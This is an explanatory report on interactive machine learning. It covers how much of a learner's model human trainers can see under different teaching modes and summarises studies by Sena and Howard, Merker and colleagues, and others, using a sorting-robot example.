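# What human trainers can see of a learner's model during interactive teaching

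## Interactive teaching and the trainer's view of the learner

In interactive machine learning, a person (the trainer) trains a machine-learning system (the learner) in short, repeated rounds. In each round, the trainer gives an input, such as an example, a score or a correction, the learner updates, and the trainer observes the result before deciding what to give next. Knox, in the lecture slides *Interactive Machine Learning*, defines the field by two conditions. The person must observe the result of learning and give input that affects further learning, and must give that input on purpose, as a teacher. The second condition excludes someone whose clicks feed a model but who does not intend to teach it.

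Trainers differ in how much of the learner's model they can observe. Some see only a robot arm's movements. Others see the learner's predictions, its confidence in them, the features that influenced them, or the rule it has learned. The right next input depends on what the learner has already learned, so a trainer who misjudges this will teach the wrong things, even if they know the task well.

### The loop and the fixed dataset

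Fails and Olsen (2003) brought the term into research on human-computer interaction with *Interactive Machine Learning*, which described a cycle of training, viewing and correcting. Their program, Crayons, let people with no background in machine learning train a classifier that labels the pixels of an image. In the example that Knox reproduces, the user wants to separate skin from background and paints a few brushstrokes on each. The program trains a classifier on those strokes and displays its labels for the whole picture. It labels too much of the hand as background, so the user paints more skin there. The next classifier finds most of the hand but also labels some of the background as skin, which the user corrects with another round of painting. Users painted only the pixels that needed correcting, so the displayed errors determined the training data.

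In training on a fixed dataset, someone collects the examples, an algorithm fits a model to them, and people assess the model afterwards. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which machine-learning practitioners grouped protein structures for biochemists. The practitioners computed a grouping, met the biochemists, noted their objections (two proteins that belonged apart, a cluster that was too small), adjusted the parameters and recomputed everything for the next meeting. The biochemists' feedback reached the model slowly, and each cycle could change the model in several ways at once. Amershi and colleagues describe updates in interactive machine learning as rapid, small and focused on one aspect of the model. A trainer who gives one input and sees one small change has a fair chance of connecting the two.

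The learner also influences the trainer. In one case study, a professional cellist who was training a program to recognise her bowing gestures learned from its output that her articulation was less precise than she had believed.

Thomaz and Cakmak, in *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, say that interactive teaching differs from ordinary supervised learning by adding a channel from the learner back to the person, which they call transparency. Without it, they argue, the trainer has no help in making the instruction better or more relevant. The trainer can see something new through this channel only as often as the learner updates. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, grade robot-teaching systems by how often the robot updates: never, once after the whole session, after each episode or sub-task, or continuously.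 They placed 20 published studies on this scale and found no system that relied on continuous updating alone, though in three of them the robot learned continuously while the trainer gave feedback at particular moments. Where the robot learned only after the session, demonstrations tended to be repetitive or overly safe, which they attribute largely to trainers being unable to see how the model responded. This is a plausible reading of a handful of experiments, since the sample is small and they do not present it as a systematic review. A separate problem with fixed datasets is that small errors carry the robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered.

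Active learning, machine teaching and interactive machine learning differ in who controls the learning process. In *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023) reserve "active learning" for systems that keep control, typically by choosing which examples to ask about, and "machine teaching" for those that human experts control. They describe interactive machine learning as a closer exchange between the system and the human.

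"Machine teaching" also has a mathematical sense: finding the set of examples that leads a given learning algorithm to a chosen result with the least teaching effort. *Human-AI Interaction Design in Machine Teaching* (Taneja, Sikka and Goel, 2022) defines the problem as choosing a dataset that minimises the learner's error plus a constant times the teaching effort, which may be measured by the number of examples or the time spent. To solve this exactly, the teacher has to know how the learner learns. In simulations reported in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026), a learner whose teacher knew its state perfectly needed about half as many rounds as a learner that chose its own questions.

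People who teach machines have no such knowledge. *Interactive machine teaching* (Ramos, Meek and colleagues, 2020) starts from the person instead. It describes a trainer who knows the subject but need not know machine learning, and who works through an iterative process that should produce models people can debug. Trainers can misjudge a learner, and some learners can also misjudge their trainers, because they draw conclusions from the trainer's choice of examples. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a mathematical review, warns that the benefit of drawing these conclusions can disappear if trainers do not choose examples the way the designers assumed.

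### Four things a trainer may see

The learned model is whatever training has produced so far. In Crayons it is a classifier, while in robotics it is often a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. It can also be an estimate of a reward function, which assigns a number to behaviour according to how good it is; the agent then looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward rises as its travel time falls. That reward is easy to write as an equation, but safe driving is far harder to express that way, which is one reason to learn the reward from people. A rollout is one run in which the learner acts according to its current policy.

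Visibility, in this report's sense, comes in four kinds:

- **Behaviour:** what the learner does in a rollout.
- **Predictions with confidence:** the answer or action the learner would choose in a given case, and how probable the model makes it.
- **Reasons:** the features that led to a particular prediction. The text classifier that Taneja and colleagues built highlights in blue the words that weighed most in its decision.
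- **Contents:** the rules, weights or other stored quantities that make up the model.

Habibian and colleagues make a coarser distinction between implicit communication, where the trainer infers what the robot has learned from its behaviour, and explicit communication, where the system extracts a signal from the model and displays it. This distinction is useful, but it groups a confidence score with a full list of rules, even though a trainer can use them quite differently.

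Watching a learner's behaviour is different from inspecting its model, because two different models can act alike on every case the trainer sees. For example, a trainer might want a robot to sort cubes, balls and prisms into a separate bin for each shape. If the trainer, for convenience, places every block in front of its correct bin during the demonstrations, the robot might instead learn to put each block in the nearest bin, a rule that fits all the demonstrations equally well.

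With three shapes and three places to lay a block, there are nine possible cases. In three of them the nearest bin is also the matching bin, and the robot sorts correctly. In the other six it fails. A cube beside the cube bin therefore hides the error and a cube beside the ball bin exposes it:

| What the trainer sees | Cube beside the cube bin | Cube beside the ball bin |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Cube goes into the cube bin; looks right | Cube goes into the ball bin; plainly wrong |
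| Prediction with confidence | "Cube bin", 98%; looks right | "Ball bin", 98%; wrong, and visible before the arm moves |
| Reasons | Distance decided; shape counted for nothing | Distance decided; shape counted for nothing |
| Contents | "Choose the bin at the smallest distance" | "Choose the bin at the smallest distance" |

The percentages are invented. Behaviour and predictions reveal the robot's wrong rule only if the trainer picks a case where that rule gives the wrong answer, and the robot's high confidence gives no sign of the error. Reasons and contents reveal the wrong rule even on the cube that the robot sorts correctly, provided that the display accurately represents the model and the trainer can understand it. A rule in one line of English is easy to understand, but access to the millions of weights in a neural network is far from enough to understand them.

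Trainers do not test blocks in random places. If they did, the chance that three independent trials would all hide the error is only 1 in 27. A trainer who arranges the test blocks as in the demonstrations can watch a hundred flawless rollouts and learn nothing about the fault. Even a block that would reveal this fault can miss others. If each block happens to have the colour of its matching bin, a robot that sorts by colour will pass all nine cases, and only a block of an unusual colour will expose the error.

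The same thing happens with reward functions. In Mirenzi and Admoni's setting, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the robot's behaviour, and the learner has to find the right weights, which can be pictured as a direction in space. The teacher shows two pieces of behaviour and marks the better one. Each pair rules out every direction that would have ranked the two the other way, leaving only directions that agree with all the teacher's choices so far. Mirenzi and Admoni point out that after one ideally chosen pair, the average of the remaining directions can match the true direction exactly while the learner is still highly uncertain. With only two features, directions up to 90 degrees off are still possible, and the average agreement with the true direction is about 0.64, where 1 is full agreement. A trainer who saw only the learner's best guess would conclude that the learner needed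 no more teaching.

A robot's behaviour can even suggest learning when there is none. Dallas and colleagues discuss three studies in which robots responded to people with gaze and movement but followed scripts or otherwise did not update their models. The trainers took these cues as signs of progress, and they altered their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing.

### Sena and Howard's framework

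*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) presents a formal model based on the gap between what the learner can do and what the trainer believes it can do. This section simplifies the paper's notation to single letters.

**T** is the target task, meaning all the cases the robot should handle and the acceptable ways of handling them. **L** is everything the learner can do with its current policy. **D** is the set of demonstrations so far. **O** is the set of rollouts the trainer has observed, usually a tiny part of L. **P** is the trainer's prior beliefs and biases, and **E** is the trainer's estimate of L. The trainer has no direct access to L and forms E from O and P. The next demonstration depends on E, P, D and the trainer's own idea of T.

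O stays small for practical reasons. One of their robots took about 25 seconds to pick a plant from a tray and drop it in a bin, and the tray held 100 plants, so checking the learner's ability completely after each demonstration would have taken more than 40 minutes. Trainers rely on prior beliefs to fill in what they haven't seen. These beliefs are hard to study on their own, and *Teaching is a Process* (2026) notes that research on trainers who are reacting to a learner masks the intuitive logic they brought with them.

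From these sets Sena and Howard derive two measures. Teaching efficacy is the share of the task that the learner has mastered:

efficacy = |L ∩ T| / |T|

The vertical bars count the members of a set and ∩ marks the overlap of two sets. Anything the robot can do outside the task is ignored. An earlier formalism wanted L and T to coincide exactly, but a robot that has also learned to pick up plants just beyond the edge of the tray has done no harm. Teaching efficiency is efficacy divided by the number of demonstrations:

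efficiency = efficacy / |D|

Real tasks have too many cases to count, so both measures need a finite set of test points. In a maze task where a robot had to reach a goal from anywhere in a start zone, Sena and Howard laid a grid of 140 points (20 by 7) over the zone. If the robot reaches the goal from 126 of them, efficacy is 126/140, or 0.90. Efficiency is then 0.90/6, or 0.15, if the trainer needed 6 demonstrations, and 0.075 if the trainer needed 12.

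Efficiency alone can mislead. A trainer who stops after one demonstration, with the robot having mastered 42 points, scores 0.30, twice the score of a trainer who covers 90% of the grid with six demonstrations. Sena and Howard stop counting demonstrations once the robot covers 90% of the grid, so trainers who carry on too long aren't penalised, but this doesn't correct the scores of those who stop too early. Efficiency and coverage are usable measures if read together. In their experiments, feedback designed to show how far the robot had generalised raised efficiency.

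### Three ways to teach badly

The framework also gives exact definitions of three teaching failures. An **incorrect demonstration** is one that does not belong to T, such as a demonstration for the wrong plant. A **missing demonstration** (the paper's term is "undemonstrated states") occurs when the trainer thinks the teaching is complete but T still contains cases that no demonstration covered and the learner cannot handle. An **ambiguous demonstration** is one so similar to earlier ones that it adds little or nothing. Sena and Howard's use of "ambiguous" is narrower than the everyday one. The fifth cube in the same spot beside the cube bin is ambiguous in their sense. The first cube there is ambiguous only in the everyday sense, because it fits two rules but still teaches the robot something.

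Incorrect demonstrations come from poor handling of the robot or lapses in attention, so a trainer could make them even with a perfect view of the learner. Missing and ambiguous demonstrations come from misjudging the learner. Trainers leave gaps when they overestimate what the robot can do, and they repeat themselves when they underestimate how much it has learned from each demonstration.

The sorting robot example shows both errors of judgement at once. After one demonstration per shape, each beside its own bin, the robot handles three of nine cases, so its efficacy is 0.33 and its efficiency is 0.11. The trainer watches those same three cases and estimates that the robot can handle all nine, six more than it can. If the trainer then adds six more demonstrations of the same kind to be safe, efficacy stays at 0.33 and efficiency falls to 0.037.

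Thomaz and Cakmak saw such gaps with real trainers when they asked 14 people to help a small tabletop robot learn what it could do with five objects. Of the trainers, 29% never noticed that a poke could tip some of the objects over, so they gave no examples of it. Most also didn't notice that the robot could grasp things placed very close to it, and kept the objects at a comfortable distance.

Ambiguous demonstrations are closely related to what Mirenzi and Admoni call teacher-model drift, which is any divergence between the teacher's model of the learner and what the learner actually believes. Their example is a household robot that learns to lay the table from several family members. One person teaches it where the cutlery goes on Monday, another corrects the position of the mug on Thursday, and then the first person returns and teaches the mug's position again. The drift occurred because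 the robot learned something while the first person was away, although nobody was mistaken about the task or how the robot learns.

The failures are harder to tell apart in practice than to define. Sena and Howard propose classing a demonstration as incorrect if efficacy falls or stays the same, and as ambiguous if efficacy hardly changes, so one that leaves efficacy unchanged can meet both criteria. In their plant-sorting study, they identified the incorrect demonstrations by eye. Missing demonstrations do not always mean that the trainer misjudged what the robot still lacked. Trainers in that study had 15 minutes per session, and some who left gaps may have known about them but run out of time.

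## What each teaching mode shows the trainer

Trainers leave gaps and repeat themselves when they misjudge the learner, and the teaching mode largely determines how much evidence they have to judge by. A trainer who gives evaluative feedback (a score for what the learner just did) watches the learner act. In demonstration, the trainer acts and the learner stores what it receives, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. The demonstrator therefore sees nothing of the learned model unless the designers add something, such as a rollout or a display.

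In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues treat every input as the answer to a query from the learner. They measure this difference by counting the queries the learner could pose in a given situation. A request for a demonstration can take only one form, so it carries no information about the learner. If the learner instead asks for a judgement of a proposed behaviour and has k feasible behaviours, there are k possible queries. Seeing which of ten equally likely behaviours the learner proposes gives the trainer log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

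Most taxonomies of human feedback classify modes by what the trainer sends. Cui and colleagues distinguish showing, categorising, sorting and evaluating. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, derived nine dimensions and seven quality criteria from a survey of 141 papers. They note that the learner's communication to the human must trade accuracy against comprehensibility, but their framework concentrates on the human's side. Modes in the same category can give the trainer very different views of the learner. For example, Cui and colleagues group scoring parts of a behaviour with taking over the controls, although a trainer who takes over no longer sees what the learner would have done next.

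### From demonstration to takeover

In offline demonstration, the learner starts learning only after the trainer has finished teaching, so trainers can notice their own fumbled movements but not weaknesses in the learned model. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) studied how 26 people taught under guidance from a learning algorithm, and excluded offline methods because the robot cannot guide teaching that has already ended.

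They also can't see which parts of the task their demonstrations left open. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the laptop doesn't matter to them, or perhaps they had too much else to attend to. In the paper's model, the probability of a demonstrated path is proportional to

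exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Each φ is the value of one feature along the path, such as distance from the laptop. Each θ is the weight the person gives that feature, and each β is how consistently they attended to it while demonstrating. Because β and θ appear only as a product, the robot can't distinguish a feature the person neglected (β near zero) from one they don't care about (θ near zero). The trainer knows which it was but gets no sign of the robot's ambiguity.

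To demonstrate a task, a trainer also needs the skill to do it with the robot's body. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students demonstrated tasks by guiding the robot's arm by hand, and by controlling it through virtual reality and with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller. Hand guidance took less practice than the other two and produced the best policies for opening a drawer and flipping a glass, but it did worse on a task that needed strong contact force. All three methods were demonstrations, so these differences came from how the students controlled the arm.

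Rollouts between demonstrations let the trainer see how the learner behaves, and notice failures, in the cases the trainer chooses to run. They don't show why the learner fails or what it would do in other cases. Rollouts also take time and require the robot to act before it is competent.

In correction or takeover, the learner acts until the trainer steps in. The trainer sees the mistake develop and supplies the right action, but doesn't see what would have followed, including any recovery the learner might have made. The work is demanding because, as Cui and colleagues point out, the trainer must decide at every moment whether to interrupt, and then what to do instead. In a less demanding version, a person only blocks catastrophic actions, which requires recognising danger but not performing the task. Corrections also have an advantage over offline demonstrations because they come from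 situations the learner itself has reached.

### Judging and choosing

A trainer giving evaluative feedback has to judge how well the learner does a task, which is often easier than doing it. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the trainer to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete without matching the athlete's performance. In a test described in their earlier survey, an agent trained with Deep TAMER, a method that learns from a person's scores, outperformed its trainers. An attentive trainer can notice any wrong action in the situations the learner reaches, but doesn't see why the learner chose it. A low score also doesn't tell the learner what to do instead.

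Some behaviour is hard to score action by action. For example, few people can tell whether a simulated creature with many joints and an unfamiliar body moved a single joint well. Asking the trainer which of two behaviours they prefer avoids this problem because they can compare outcomes. The clips of each behaviour can be as short as one or two seconds, and Zhang and colleagues cite work in which the amount of human feedback was as little as 1% of the number of agent actions.

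A preference query shows less of the learned model than it appears to. The learner may have picked the two clips because the trainer's answer would be informative, so neither clip necessarily shows what it would do on its own. The trainer also can't see which clip the learner favours, and may be unable to express what is wrong with them. If a robot offers two equally bad ways to grasp an object, choosing one does not tell it what a good grasp is.

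### Answering questions and reading the model

When the learner asks about particular cases, its questions can show the trainer where it is uncertain, provided it chooses them by uncertainty. The questions don't reveal errors about which the learner is confident. The trainer needs to know the answers and tolerate the interruptions. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research in which a constant stream of questions bored people, and some reported losing track of what they were teaching.

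When trainers give feedback on explanations, they can see the features behind a prediction and object to them, so they can notice when the learner reaches a right answer for a wrong reason. They have to know which features should matter, and they can't see whatever the explanation omits.

Readable rules give the fullest view of the learned model. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) tested a system that turned people's demonstrations and spoken commentary into a program they could inspect and correct. Of its 20 users, 16 found the program's flow of decisions easy to understand, and 18 found it easy to correct what the system had learned. The programs became 16.68% more complete on average after feedback, although most users had time for only one round. The gain varied widely (standard deviation 18.52), so some users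 probably improved their programs very little. Trainers also have to work out what the rules imply in untried situations, which gets harder as the number of rules grows.

| Mode | What the trainer sees before giving input | What stays hidden | Weaknesses the trainer can notice | Skill and effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline demonstration | The task and their own performance | The whole learned model | Only their own slips | Performing the task; often physical work |
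| Demonstration with rollouts in between | Behaviour in the cases they run | Reasons; untried cases | Failures in those cases | Performing the task; time for each rollout |
| Correction or takeover | Behaviour up to the moment they step in | Reasons; what the learner would have done next | Mistakes as they develop | Performing the task; constant attention and quick reactions |
| Evaluative feedback | The learner's latest actions | Reasons; untried cases | Wrong actions in situations the learner reaches | Judging the task; steady attention |
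| Preference between two behaviours | Two possible behaviours | Which one the learner favours | Bad options, if the learner offers them | Comparing outcomes; little physical work |
| Answering queries | The cases the learner asks about | Errors about which it is confident | Gaps the learner has registered | Knowing the answers; tolerating interruptions |
| Feedback on explanations | A prediction and the features behind it | Whatever the explanation omits | Right answers for wrong reasons | Knowing which features should matter; reading time |
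| Editing readable rules | The rules themselves | Consequences nobody has worked out | Wrong or missing rules, before the learner acts | Reading rules and tracing their effects |

### The sorting robot in four modes

The teaching mode affects how soon the trainer discovers that the sorting robot has learned a wrong rule. Suppose the robot has learned to put every block in the nearest bin. If blocks then appear at random in front of the three bins, each block has a two-in-three chance of exposing the error.

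With offline demonstration, the trainer doesn't discover the robot's nearest-bin rule during teaching. The first sign of it appears when the robot is in use, after 1.5 blocks on average. But if the trainer keeps demonstrating with randomly placed blocks, they will soon carry a cube from the ball bin to the cube bin. That contradicts the rule, and the robot may abandon it. The trainer would then have fixed a fault without knowing it existed, and would have no way to check the fix.

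With evaluative feedback, the trainer also sees the first misplaced block after an average of 1.5 blocks, but sees it while the robot is still in training. The trainer can't identify the robot's rule from one mistake, because a cube in the ball bin could mean either that the robot chooses the nearest bin or that it confuses cubes with balls. To tell which, the trainer can place a cube beside the prism bin. A robot that chooses the nearest bin will put the cube in the prism bin, while one that confuses the shapes will put it in the ball bin.

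In preference teaching, the trainer might compare two clips of a cube that starts beside the ball bin. In one, the robot puts the cube in the ball bin, and in the other it carries the cube to the cube bin. Choosing the second clip counts against the nearest-bin rule, but the trainer may never learn that the robot had been following that rule. Whether the robot asks this question depends on how uncertain it is. If it gives equal odds to sorting by distance and sorting by shape, an error-free answer provides one bit of information. If it gives distance a 98% probability, the expected information falls to 0.14 bits, and the robot may ask about something else first.

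When the rules are readable, the trainer can find the rule "choose the bin at the smallest distance" before the robot moves another block, and replace distance with shape.

### Studies that compare modes

Bignold and colleagues compared judging actions with recommending them in Mountain Car, a simulation in which an underpowered car has to drive back and forth across a valley until it has enough speed to reach a hilltop. Twenty students with no experience of machine learning took part, ten in each mode. One group pressed a key to agree or disagree with the car's last action, and the other recommended left or right for the next. Both groups had heard the solution beforehand and had half a second per step to respond.

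The people who recommended actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps, and their advice was correct almost twice as often. They also advised on a larger share of the available steps, but that difference had a p-value of 0.11. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the modes had no effect, and the usual limit is 0.05.) Bignold and colleagues raised the limit to 0.1146 because of the small sample, which equals the p-value of one of their comparisons. The differences in the number of steps (p = 0.037) and in accuracy don't depend on the higher limit.

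The accuracy gap may have little to do with people's ability to judge. Bignold and colleagues suggest that it came largely from delay. The best direction for the car is usually the same from one step to the next, so a recommendation that arrives a step late is usually still right. A late judgement, however, attaches to a different action, and an untrained car changes its actions almost at random. Both groups watched the car, but participants who recommended actions also saw their advice take effect, because the car always carried it out on the next step.

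Other comparisons vary something besides the mode. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), people taught a robot arm with two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences, while a rival algorithm received two demonstrations and four preferences. Both algorithms received six inputs, but the study was designed to compare algorithms and doesn't rank the modes. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared hand guidance, a joystick and gestures. Participants reported how much they trusted the learned behaviour, which reflects their estimate of the learner rather than its ability.

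Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, compared the workload ratings of 12 people who answered preference queries with those of 12 others who had guided a robot arm by hand in the group's demonstration study. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for preferences and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for preferences and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.205). Without physical demand, the gap narrowed to 20.1 against 22.7. Answering preference queries was less physically demanding, but there is little evidence here that it took less mental effort.

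### Why comparisons rarely isolate visibility

Modes differ in how much each input tells the learner as well as in what they show the trainer. Cui and colleagues measure the first of these as information gain:

gain = H(ω) − min E[H(ω | c)]

Here ω stands for the learner's parameters and H for uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty before the input. The second is the expected uncertainty after the learner asks its best query and receives the answer c.

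Suppose the sorting robot has no idea which of the three bins a cube belongs in, so each has a probability of one third. A trainer who names the right bin supplies log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the trainer instead judges a guess, the guess will be right one time in three, and the judgement supplies 0.92 bits on average. A group of trainers who named bins would probably produce better robots than a group who judged guesses, even if both had watched the same behaviour. The difference in information grows with the number of possible actions. With eight, naming the best one can supply three bits, while a right-or-wrong judgement can supply at most one.

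*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) shows how much results can vary between kinds of feedback even when no trainer sees the learner. The researchers used a program to generate six kinds: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of which kinds of situation and action are good, and preferences between such descriptions. They trained agents on each kind in ten simulated environments. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Because no person watched anything, every difference came from the data and the way the algorithms used it. In an experiment that compares human demonstrators with human judges, these effects are mixed with whatever the people gained from watching.

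A cleaner test keeps the mode the same and varies only what the trainer sees. Merker and colleagues did this with demonstrations in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Twelve people heard the task's four aims, which were to keep a mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people. They then guided a real robot arm as it carried the mug. The robot had already learned from demonstrations that neglected one of these aims. Each participant gave three new demonstrations in each of three conditions: after seeing nothing, after watching the robot follow one path based on its current reward function, and after receiving a sentence that named the neglected feature.

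Reward, normalised to the range of the test paths, rose by 0.021 after the explanation but fell by 0.016 after the rollout and by 0.018 when participants received no information. The rollout and no-information conditions didn't differ detectably (p = 0.966). After watching a rollout, participants often misidentified the feature that the robot had failed to learn.

The explanation's advantage is harder to interpret because explaining changed the learning algorithm as well as the trainer's knowledge. After an explanation, the algorithm weighted the new demonstrations on the assumption that they were mainly about the named feature. Without that weighting, the same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, they no longer differed significantly.

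The explanation appears to have influenced how people taught. Participants reported concentrating on the named feature, and their demonstrations varied more on the others. The weighting was also justified only because the robot had told people what to attend to. The system as a whole therefore benefited, but the experiment doesn't establish that an unchanged algorithm learns more from a better-informed trainer's demonstrations. The test was also favourable because the explanation always named the correct feature. In ordinary use, the robot would have to infer the feature from how much the earlier demonstrations varied, and it could be wrong.

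The preference study in *Asking Smarter Questions* gives stronger evidence for explanations, with a similar complication. Another 12 people answered ten queries per task, with and without a sentence naming the feature in question. The learned rewards were significantly better with the sentence, and participants reported a lower workload. But in Merker and colleagues' method, the sentence also makes the robot treat the answer as a statement about the named feature alone. This assumption caused problems in their simulations when only one feature was in doubt. Explanations helped over the first few queries, but the reward then declined because the robot could no longer learn from the answers how to balance that feature against the rest. One participant was likewise unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

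### Choosing a mode

Three questions about the trainer and the task narrow the choice.

1. **Can the trainer perform the task with the learner's body or controls?** If so, demonstration and correction are worth trying first, because they tell the learner what to do as well as whether it went wrong. If the trainer understands the task but can't perform it, they should judge the learner's behaviour.
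2. **Can the trainer judge the task?** Someone who can assess each action as it happens can give evaluative feedback. Someone who can recognise only a good result should compare whole behaviours. A trainer who can do neither shouldn't be teaching through behaviour, though they may still recognise a wrong rule if the model is readable.
3. **Is it safe to let an unfinished learner act?** If it is, the trainer should watch rollouts whatever the mode, and take over when they can perform the task. If it isn't, they can demonstrate offline or judge the learner's behaviour in simulation.

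Simulation is sometimes better than a real robot with a safety filter. Merker and colleagues showed their preference queries in simulation because arbitrary paths could be dangerous on a real arm. A filter would have let through only acceptable behaviour, and they cite evidence that a reward learned from such data overrates behaviour people would reject. The filter would also have made the learner look better to the trainer than it was.

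For the sorting robot, the answer to all three questions is yes, since a misplaced block does no harm. The trainer should place the blocks at random so that mistakes can appear, let the robot sort, and take over when it heads for the wrong bin. If the robot can display its rule, the trainer should read that first.

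## Choosing which learned behaviour to show

A trainer who teaches by demonstration and has time for only a few rollouts must choose which to watch. They can watch none until they have finished teaching, have the robot repeat the case they just demonstrated, pick test cases themselves, or run a fixed set of tests spread over the task. Sena and Howard compared these four options on a robot that picks plants. In their earlier, simpler maze experiment, a map let trainers see how the robot would do in every test case at once.

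### Seeing the whole maze

Thirty people with no background in robotics or machine learning taught the maze task by gripping the end of a lightweight robot arm and guiding it past two obstacles to the goal. The robot fitted a statistical model to these paths and couldn't improve by practising, so its success depended entirely on the demonstrations.

Each person taught the task in three phases. In one, they saw nothing of what the robot had learned and gave as many demonstrations as they thought it needed. In another, they saw a map after every demonstration showing the path the robot would now take from each of the 140 points in the test grid, with successes in green and failures in red. The remaining phase kept the map and added rules for where to start demonstrations. Trainers started the first one anywhere, then started others within 4 cm of that point until green paths surrounded it.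 After that, they started within 4 cm of a successful starting point, in the area with the most red.

Median efficiency, the share of the task mastered per demonstration, was 7.6% without feedback, 13.4% with the map, and 14% with the map and rules. Efficiency was higher in both map conditions than without feedback (p = 0.006 and p = 0.017), but the two didn't differ detectably from each other (p = 0.801). A trainer who covers 90% of the grid in about seven demonstrations scores 13.4%. Without the map, people tended to stop too early, and only seven of the 30 taught the robot reasonably well. Everyone came close to full coverage once they had the map.

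Practice may explain part of this gain. Sena and Howard number the conditions 1 to 3, with no feedback first and the rules last, and don't mention varying the order. If everyone followed that order, they had practised guiding the arm through the maze before they saw the map. That order would also weaken the case for the rules, which hardly raised efficiency even though people had had the most practice by then.

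### Five plants out of a hundred

For the plant task, Sena and Howard recruited 36 workers at a horticultural site who knew plant sorting but not robotics. The workers demonstrated by guiding the robot's arm by hand, and each taught the robot from scratch in three sessions of up to 15 minutes.

The participants were in four groups of nine. One group saw no rollouts until a session was over. Another saw the robot repeat each demonstration straight after they gave it. A third could ask for a rollout on any plant at any time. The last group watched the robot attempt the same five plants after every demonstration, the four at the corners of the tray and one in the centre.

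| Rollouts during teaching | Mean efficiency | Efficiency in third session | Demonstrations that added little | Plants left uncovered | Demonstrations for the wrong plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.78% | 11.35% | 54 | 499 | 4 |
| Replay of the last demonstration | 13.89% | 11.94% | 51 | 619 | 0 |
| Tests the trainer picked | 15.34% | 13.70% | 39 | 485 | 3 |
| Five spread-out tests | 23.54% | 27.04% | 6 | 827 | 3 |

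The spread-out tests scored higher on efficiency than each of the other conditions (p < 0.001 in every comparison), but the results didn't support the hypothesis that watching any kind of rollout helps.

Sena and Howard describe the gains in their two experiments as a "169–180% improvement". These figures are ratios to the baseline, so an unchanged score would count as 100%. In the maze, the score of 13.4% was 1.76 times the baseline of 7.6%, a gain of 76%. In the plant task, the score of 23.54% was 1.68 times the average of the other three groups, a gain of 68%. The gain over trainers who picked their own tests was 53%.

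Replay failed because it tests the robot only in situations where the trainer has just helped it. For example, a sorting robot that puts every block in the nearest bin will pass any replay in which the block starts beside its correct bin. Replay may still help trainers catch their own slips, since nobody in the replay group left a demonstration of the wrong plant uncorrected. But the other groups left only three or four such errors each, so this could be chance.

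Trainers who picked their own tests could have chosen the same five plants, but they did little better than those who saw nothing. Sena and Howard conclude that untrained novices can't be expected to know how to test generalisation. A trainer who believes that the robot can handle the far corner has little reason to test it there. But the groups also differed in how much they saw, because the group shown the spread-out plants had to watch five rollouts per demonstration, while those who picked their own tests could watch as few as they liked. Requiring trainers to watch five rollouts on plants of their own choosing would show how much of the benefit came from the spread.

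The spread-out group also left the most plants uncovered. If the totals include all 27 sessions in each group, as their size suggests, each group had 2,700 plants to cover. The spread-out group's robots failed to master 31% of them, compared with 18% for the group that saw nothing. A grower who needed a working robot might therefore have preferred the second group's teaching, even though it was less efficient. The spread-out group scored higher on efficiency because it gave far fewer demonstrations, roughly three per session compared with six.

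A lack of time may be the reason. At about 25 seconds per rollout, each set of five took two minutes, so a session had room for about six rounds even if the demonstrations were equally quick. Alternatively, trainers may have seen all five plants succeed and assumed the rest of the tray would too. Sena and Howard raise both possibilities, but their results don't settle the matter.

The advantage of spread-out tests also took time to appear. In the first session, the group with these tests didn't differ significantly from the replay group or from those who picked their own tests. By the third session, it was clearly ahead of all three other groups. Those groups didn't improve with repetition, so practice alone is less likely to explain the gain in the maze.

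### Picking tests as the learner changes

A fixed set of tests becomes less informative once the robot passes them all. Random tests have a similar problem when failures are rare. A robot that handles 90% of cases has a 59% chance of passing five random tests in a row.

Displays that cover many cases can help people find a model's failures. Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, asked 20 employees of a technology company to find mistakes by image-recognition models that were more than 90% accurate. The images came from video of a construction site. Half the participants searched with a query language. The others also had a timeline of the model's predictions and a chart that compared two models, so they could look for images where only one model had found a worker, which meant at least one of the two was wrong.

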